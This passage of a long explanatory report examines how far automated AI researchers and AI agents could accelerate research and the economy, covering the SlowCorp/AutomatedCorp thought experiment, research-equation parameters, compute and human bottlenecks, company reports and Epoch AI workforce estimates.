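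People then have to check which results are right. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*), which leaves roughly 400 without it. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the original question.

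Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic in optimisation or physical science, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written so much that the two researchers expect a full review to take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Until someone can review the rest, running more copies mostly adds to the unreviewed work.

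### A search through DNA databases

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Together, the agents did at most about 20,000 hours of work, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for a little over two years.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as one his team had already made. CNN reported that the team had shared its finding with Claude but had not published it (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New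 York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

A database search can be done in parallel because each agent can examine different sequences. A small human team had already found essentially the same system, so the 950 agents probably made the search faster without finding anything people could not. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Biologists will probably have to find out in the laboratory, where adding agents does not make cells grow faster.

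## An AI company with 200,000 fast researchers

AI research experiments run on computers and need no living cells. A company whose models matched its best researchers could therefore give them all of its research, then use the better models they built to continue it. But training and testing models takes many chips, which extra researchers don't provide.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster an AI company with 200,000 fast researchers would progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of the essay with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland.

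| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Talent | all at the median of a leading AI company | a normal mixture | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its 200,000 copies of the AI each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. The company still has 10 million chips, but to these researchers the chips seem 50 times slower, as if the company had only 200,000 chips. All three companies get the same total computing, 10 million chip-years.

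Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much time, staff and talent makes progress ten times slower, then gaining at least as much should make it about ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times faster. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation.

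The jump in headcount is deliberately uneven. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, while SlowCorp has a fifth of it, because each additional researcher adds less in a larger organisation. The essay assumes a parallelisation exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Since

$$5^{0.7} \approx 3.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50^{0.3} \approx 3.2,$$

each step roughly triples the speed of research. If 50 times as much working time counted in full, AutomatedCorp would progress about 160 times as fast as NormalCorp, even without its better talent. The guess of 20 therefore already allows for something else, presumably the fixed supply of chips, to take away most of the advantage.

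Greenblatt assumes that each copy needs about ten H100s, so 200,000 copies would use a fifth of the company's chips. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some gain from better coordination and from passing easy tasks to weaker models, so each copy would think less than 17 times as fast as a person.

AutomatedCorp does 10 million researcher-years of work in a year. That is within the range that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's work for a day. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's.

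### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. With the same land, a farm would grow far less wheat if it had a hundredth of the water, but hardly any more if it had a hundred times as much. Similarly, SlowCorp could lose a lot from having too few researchers while AutomatedCorp gained little from having too many. Greenblatt replies that the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, so the present balance can't be the only one that works. Companies also can't get much faster or much better employees at any price, so they haven't chosen today's level of talent as the ideal.

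A commenter on *Slow corporations* answered that AI research had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp's staff would suddenly have 625,000 chips each and no idea what to do with them, and an ordinary training run would not finish within their week. If the field had always worked under such conditions, training runs would take a day and companies would have automated much more of the routine testing. SlowCorp would still be slower in that world, but the commenter could not guess by how much. This seems to be a weakness in the argument, because part of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from being unprepared, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit.

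Experiments are also limited by calendar time. AutomatedCorp's researchers get fifty years of working time, but the company has only one calendar year, which is too short for a five-year training run. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this and assume that companies can spread their experiments over as many chips as they need. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. Researchers who work 50 times as fast as people would experience that as more than twelve years of waiting, and they could complete at most four such runs in sequence during the year, the same as NormalCorp.

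The researchers could still run many smaller experiments. Greenblatt expects that by then, better methods would let a company train a model as capable as GPT-4 in about a week on 100 H100s. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could also keep improving one model after its main training run instead of starting again, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

Greenblatt concedes more about the one-week limit, because people lose time when they start or switch projects, which makes a year worth more than 52 separate weeks. Fifty years might also be worth more than 50 times one year, but he thinks the one-week limit would be harsher. Readers who find it too harsh can give SlowCorp two weeks.

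The comparison is also uneven in talent, because the best researchers matter more than typical ones. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only raises everyone else to the level of its best. In a symmetrical version, AutomatedCorp's best researchers would be better than any human. Greenblatt left that out to keep the example within the range of human ability, so the estimate of 20 comes almost entirely from speed, number and higher average talent.

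The essay simply assumes that the copies think differently enough from one another. Another commenter expected a thousand AI research groups to have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt, replying to broader doubts about how the copies would explore new ideas, argued that AI systems could probably organise themselves better than people do, partly because they could experiment with how they work. That may be true eventually, but today's models share their blind spots, so 200,000 copies would probably explore far fewer ideas than 200,000 people.

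Greenblatt replies to such objections in general by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have as much computing power. NormalCorp would look to them as AutomatedCorp looks to us. If they argued that faster researchers would hardly help, they would be wrong, at least if SlowCorp really is much slower than NormalCorp. Anyone who makes the same argument about people needs a reason to believe that the benefits of speed end just above human speed. This is a good reply to a vague feeling that chips must be the limit, but measurements of how AI research works could still show that it is wrong.

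For now, the closest thing to such measurements is expert opinion. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster if each employee were replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. Others thought that better planning and fewer subtle mistakes could get much more out of each experiment. The sample is small and biased, since all five came from the interviewers' own networks, and the interviews took place in March 2024, but their highest estimate does not exceed Greenblatt's best guess.

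### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $E$ is the amount of research labour, $\lambda$ is the parallelisation exponent, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $E^\lambda/A^\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of the software's quality halves the percentage growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

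A company of people can offset this only by hiring. Once AI does all the research, better software also provides more research labour, because the same chips can run more researchers or better ones. If $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Progress then speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for speeding up as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$.

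Chan and colleagues work through an example with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

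That result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for $r$ includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues expect $r$ to fall below 1 eventually in any case, because software can't improve forever on a fixed number of chips.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if people never duplicated one another's work. A likelier explanation is that companies bought far more chips while hiring more people, so the estimate attributes some of the chips' effect to the researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make $r$ look too high. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting people who published papers, although much of the relevant work happens inside companies that publish little.

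Other estimates are much lower. A participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations* said 0.4 was about the lowest figure people use and thought it came from studies of software engineering. Experiments with teams of AI agents imply values of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, though each value comes from a single kind of task and at most fifteen agents.

These differences greatly affect estimates of the first jump in speed after automation. If we treat AutomatedCorp's fast copies as 2,500 times as many ordinary researchers, research becomes about 10 times as fast with a $\lambda$ of 0.3, 23 times as fast with 0.4, and about 240 times as fast with 0.7. Greenblatt and Lifland avoid some of this uncertainty by counting speed separately from headcount, since one person who works for 50 years doesn't have to coordinate with anybody.

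### How many researchers current tools can use

Trammell objects that the standard equation allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. But with a $\lambda$ of 0.4, the equation implies that about 600 billion times as many engineers could do a year's work in ten minutes.

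Trammell therefore limits the labour that research can use to the amount that the available parallelisation technology can divide up, coordinate and put back together. For instance, an accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit because many engineers could test changes at once without stopping the production line. Trammell thinks such tools improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers usually held research back more than this limit did. Automation could reverse this by supplying researchers faster than anyone can find ways to use them.

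What happens after that depends on how fast the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the standard equation still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

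Copies of an AI researcher may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share memories, code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. The copies also presumably won't leave to found a competitor, which some economic models suggest would speed up progress a lot.

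This objection applies more strongly to extra copies than to extra speed. If only 4,000 researchers could work usefully with current tools, AutomatedCorp would lose the factor of three from its headcount but keep the fifty-fold gain in working time. Its advantage before allowing for chips would fall from about 160 to about 50. Trammell's limit matters more in a longer feedback loop, because a model has a maximum speed on any given chips. Once a company reaches that speed, more efficient software mostly provides more copies.

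Chan and colleagues support Trammell's general point. Economists have tested the standard equation on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not apply to a workforce that grows a hundredfold within months.

Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small program that trains language models, run more efficiently. They could find the group size at which the agents mostly repeat one another's work, then improve the coordination tools and measure how far that size rises. Keeping the problem and time fixed is meant to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Existing experiments with up to 1,024 agents cover part of this, but the largest used an ordinary programming task,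 and none shows how quickly better tools raise the limit.

### Whether chips for experiments are the bottleneck

Better tools would not help if the agents ran out of chips to test their ideas on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how far research labour can replace computing, using a standard measure called the elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$). If $\sigma$ is above 1, careful thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, but if it is below 1, adding more of either input eventually achieves almost nothing without more of the other.

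Suppose a company gets 2,500 times as much research labour and no more chips, and that the two inputs start out equally important. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a $\sigma$ of 2 would multiply its effective research effort by about 650. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, effort would not quite double, and even unlimited labour could only double it. With a $\sigma$ that low, progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, partly because if ideas did become easier to find, progress might have accelerated without limit even with a fixed number of human researchers.

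Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$ from how companies responded to changing prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period, so if labour and computing can replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards computing. Their estimate is 2.58, which means that when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%.

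Their other estimate counts experiments instead of computing. A method that improves a small model may fail on a large one, so companies may have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as their best. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research computing by the amount it used to train its main models, to get the number of nearly full-size experiments it could run. They estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

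The estimates conflict because computing became cheaper, while the leading models grew so quickly that testing an idea at their scale became more expensive, even relative to salaries. In both estimates, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the price that matters is that of computing, this suggests that they were using it to replace labour, but if it is that of a full-size experiment, they probably needed the experiments despite the rising price.

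Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and the second estimate depends on that number. The first estimate uses better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the first estimate were right.

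The dispute also affects Greenblatt's reply about the ten-million-fold growth in computing. The number of full-size experiments hardly grew over those years, so if that number is what matters, we can learn little from that history about what happens when the balance between researchers and experiments changes. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they reduce the computing needed for the main training run and the experiments in the same proportion.

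One suggestion in the discussion of *Slow corporations* is that AutomatedCorp's AI researchers could aim for a smaller model. They could plan for a training run about a thousandth the size of the largest it could run, then do many experiments near that scale. This would give up roughly four years' worth of improvements in algorithms, but it might be worthwhile if research went 20 times faster.

It would fail for methods that work only on large models. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human ratings, which may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers limited to models of GPT-2's size might never have learned how useful the method was. But some ideas that people developed on much smaller models, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, still work at the largest scale. The bottleneck probably exists for only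 some kinds of idea, and a single value of $\sigma$ can't show how many ideas it affects.

### More AI researchers or more kinds of research task

The models so far measure research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Tadepalli is right, adding students would not make up for their lower ability, just as running Vinge's dog faster would not give it human insight.

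Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. Better efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and better capability lets those researchers do more kinds of work.

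Efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If $L$ is the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ the share of tasks AI can do, then even unlimited copies cannot raise research capacity above

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}.$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, a company whose AI can do half the tasks could reach at most about 6 times its capacity with people alone, however many copies it ran. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Both limits are for a company that moves all its people to the tasks that AI can't do.

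Greater capability alone also can't raise research capacity indefinitely. If AI can do more tasks but the company can't run more copies, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work. Research capacity can never exceed the combined labour of the people and the copies.

Runaway progress therefore requires both to improve fast enough:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\varepsilon)\beta.$$

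When AI technology improves by 1%, the work done per unit of computing rises by $\eta$% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$%. Growth can keep accelerating only if $\eta$ and $\mu$ are both large enough, because neither can make up for a shortfall in the other.

To test the conditions, Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with the growth in research effort that produced it. In the main estimate for efficiency, the computing AI needs for a fixed task fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress keeps accelerating only if that figure is above 2, so this condition holds by a very small margin (1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, where anything above 1 is enough).

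Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person needs for the software and research tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for a little under half of the growth in task length, and more computing power for the rest. If only the software part is included, the ratio for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

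Both ratios are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that drew each input from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges only reflect how much the published estimates disagree. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of its growth range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Runaway progress occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

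This isn't necessarily evidence that a shortage of copies will limit AI research more than a shortage of ability. Tadepalli counts any improvement on a task that AI can already do as efficiency, including better work for the same money. An AI that became much better than people at choosing research directions would therefore count as more efficient, not more capable. Within each task, the model still assumes that enough cheap, adequate work can replace excellent work, an assumption Tadepalli rejects for research as a whole.

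The model also leaves out two things that matter for AutomatedCorp. It includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips for their experiments, and it leaves out full automation because it assumes that some tasks always require people. It therefore describes the earlier period, when a company can have an enormous number of fast copies and still have to wait for its human staff.

### What AI companies report

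Leading companies seem to be in that period now. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. AI did a much smaller share of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, though that share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

If AI can do roughly 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula limits research capacity to about 2.2 times what people could do alone, even with unlimited copies. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, research would be at most about 50% faster. The formula leaves out the help AI gives people with the other tasks, so the real gain could be larger. But it shows how AI can write nearly all of a company's code without making its research many times faster.

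In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend. The company attributed the higher score to more computing and organisational investment.

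Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reported him saying that agents now control part of the company's computing and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, but that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, was still far away. Two days later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October.

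These statements don't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before, if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measured speed-up, and four releases in five weeks are better evidence of the company's schedule than of how fast its models are improving, since the four offer different trade-offs between speed and depth.

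The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario that Lifland helped write, goes further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026. All the update's authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down a lot. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

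The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. This supports a modest speed-up better than a twenty-fold one, because the gains so far come from AI that still works alongside people. If the forecast is right, though, a company could have something like AutomatedCorp's workforce within about a year, since Greenblatt took the number and speed of AutomatedCorp's AI copies largely from *AI 2027*.

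Chan and colleagues think productivity gains so far are still too small to sustain an acceleration, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close. To check this, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Companies publish little of this, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it.

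## Millions of fast AI workers in the economy

A company that can run 200,000 copies of a researcher can also rent out copies to others. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that by about 2027 the chips that train a leading model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. According to Fortune (2026), he compares this to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, so he has in mind top experts rather than typical people. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

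Amodei doesn't expect such a country to transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. He argues that we should ask what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful, the way a lack of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots.

Several things slow progress in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and trials in people often take years. Good data is scarce because a measurement usually mixes the effect a biologist wants to see with thousands of others. Living things are so complicated that it is hard to change one part predictably, and regulators add further delays. Amodei regards the laws of physics as absolute, but he expects AI to get around many of the other limits, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones.

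He still thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

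Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The first would be at least as fast on average, so he objects to the short deadline. Some experiments have to follow others, and one year is too short for enough rounds of them.

Clinical trials show why the quality of work matters as well as the amount. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a very large trial to detect the benefit. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. An AI workforce would therefore get quicker trials if it found better drugs, but would lengthen the queue for trials if it only found more drugs of today's kind.

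### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate the size of this workforce for the research group Epoch AI. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye start with the memory shipments they expect from 2025 to 2027. They calculate how many chips can be made with that memory, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

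The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using today's best models, a range that also appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so together they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

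Many of these chips don't exist yet, and companies will use some of them for training and research. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that only a fifth of the computing serves paying customers. That fifth would still do as many hours of work as 28 million to 140 million employees. At current prices, this work would cost customers between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that or prices fall, many agents will have nothing to do.

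For now, a shortage seems more likely than a glut. Sevilla (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which is also growing quickly. Li (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*) finds that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The two rates differ because a chip's speed at running agents also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips, both of which Li's measure includes (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Three more years of 4.6-fold annual growth would multiply the number of agents by almost 100, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

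All these estimates measure work in hours, but an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

### Cognitive industrialisation

Suppose that models stopped gaining new abilities altogether. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI would still change the economy greatly, because the same work would keep getting cheaper. Their estimate that costs fall at least fourfold a year combines two trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and better methods reduce the computing a given task needs about threefold. After $t$ years, a job that now costs $C$ would cost

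$$\frac{C}{4^{t}}.$$

A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would therefore cost about $250,000 in six years ($4^6$ is 4,096) and about $15,000 in eight.

The prices customers pay have fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the billion-dollar job would cost about $200 after six years. But some of this drop comes from competition between suppliers, who can't cut their profit margins forever.

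Genewein and colleagues call the result cognitive industrialisation. Cheap AI would turn machine thinking into a commodity that customers could buy from many interchangeable suppliers, just as factories turned handmade goods into standard products. They imagine that almost anyone could repeat an effort like the Navier–Stokes run for a few dollars. The arithmetic roughly supports this, since the $6.5 million of tokens for that run would cost about $1,600 in six years and $6 in ten.

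When a model gets cheaper, many more people can use it on hard problems, even though it is no more capable. Hardly any mathematicians could spend $6.5 million on a question, but most could spend $1,600. The value of this wider access depends on how many problems of similar difficulty remain.

Genewein and colleagues mention several reasons why costs might fall more slowly. Much useful work may need larger models, which take more computing power. Companies may use new chips for AI research instead of serving customers. Competitors, such as attackers and defenders in computer security, may have to pay for the best model available even if last year's has become cheap.

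### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much such a workforce could advance technology as a whole. They use a version of the research equation with a parallelisation exponent of 0.75, and assume that ideas become harder to find at the rate economists have estimated for the past century. Research effort grew by about 4% a year in that period, which in their model improves technology by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. To get the same improvement in ten years, research effort would have to grow roughly 600-fold over the decade.

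The paper's conservative scenario starts when AI systems do as much research as all human researchers. It assumes that training runs then stop growing, methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the chips for running models double each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (The paper later gives ten-billion-fold, but its calculation uses the lower figure.) Technology would become about 50 times as productive, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the old pace.

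This assumes that ten million times as many copies do ten million times as much research work, and that the exponent of 0.75 still holds at that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with a less favourable alternative. If researchers run out of work that they can do at the same time, the growth rate of technology might depend only on the logarithm of research effort $S$:

$$g = \theta\ln S$$

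Suppose technology now grows by 1.5% a year and that a small increase in research effort has the same effect as in the original model. Multiplying $S$ by ten million then raises growth to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the starting rate. A century of progress in a decade requires about ten times the usual rate, so this would barely be enough even if ideas never became harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption.

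### Experiments and factories

Most research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by treating total research effort as

$$C^{0.7}P^{0.3},$$

where $C$ is thinking and $P$ is physical labour and equipment. If thinking grows ten-million-fold and nothing physical is added, effort still grows about 80,000-fold, far more than the 600-fold they need.

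That formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment at the same rate. Labour and capital replace each other less easily in US manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 there, compared with 1 in the formula. If the elasticity between thinking and equipment in research were also 0.7, and equipment stayed the same, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only about 17-fold. The estimate of 300 years therefore depends much more on how well thinking can replace experiments than on how many millions of copies there are.

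Nobody knows whether research resembles manufacturing in this respect. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to design experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that a century's worth of progress could come from fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, even if medicine made little progress. But if software improved a hundredfold and buildings and drugs didn't improve at all, most people's lives would change less than one would expect from the average improvement.

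Companies would have good reason to build more laboratories and factories, but a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build. Even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built unusually quickly, took ten months. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories devote three quarters of their capacity to building more factories, which takes two years, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. In that time, AI research effort in the conservative scenario would grow more than 50-fold.

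More research also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, warn against judging science by the number of papers. A paper helps others only after someone has read it, checked it and built on it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures track the adoption of AI and don't measure how much mathematical understanding has grown.

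### Work that still needs a person

People can hold up a job even when it involves no experiments. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a job as a series of $E$ decisions. A fraction $\nu$ of them are novel, which means that the agent can't predict what the person in charge wants and has to be told. The person also spends time on checking the work ($c_v$), correcting errors ($c_c$) and dividing the job into pieces ($c_d$). The total human effort is

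$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)E.$$

A better agent makes the numbers in brackets smaller. But as long as any of them stays above zero, a job twice as large takes twice as much human effort.

In Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions were novel. With an ordinary agent, the person spent 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of telling the agent what to do once. With a much more accurate agent that fixed most of its own mistakes, this fell to 0.36, of which 0.30 went on the novel decisions. Even a perfect agent could therefore make someone who used to make every decision only about 3.3 times as productive, no matter how fast it ran or how many copies were running.

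Liang admits that the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. An agent that learned the person's wishes as it worked could avoid the limit. If the share of decisions that were novel fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, doubling the size of the job would add only a fixed amount of human effort.

The model also treats every decision that is new to the agent as one a person must make, which isn't always true. OpenAI's researchers did not, and could not, specify the steps of the Navier–Stokes proof. When someone can state a goal in a sentence and a machine can check whether it has been met, human effort need not grow with the length of the solution. Liang's limit applies better to jobs such as product design or city planning, where people often discover what they want only by seeing a draft.

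Groups of people decide even more slowly than individuals. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. A 15-day wait would be equivalent to about two years for a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person.

### Research or ordinary work

Epoch AI argues that most of the economic value of AI will come from ordinary work rather than research, the main focus of Amodei and of MacAskill and Moorhouse. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Epoch AI estimates that formal research and development, including publicly funded work, accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on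 labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

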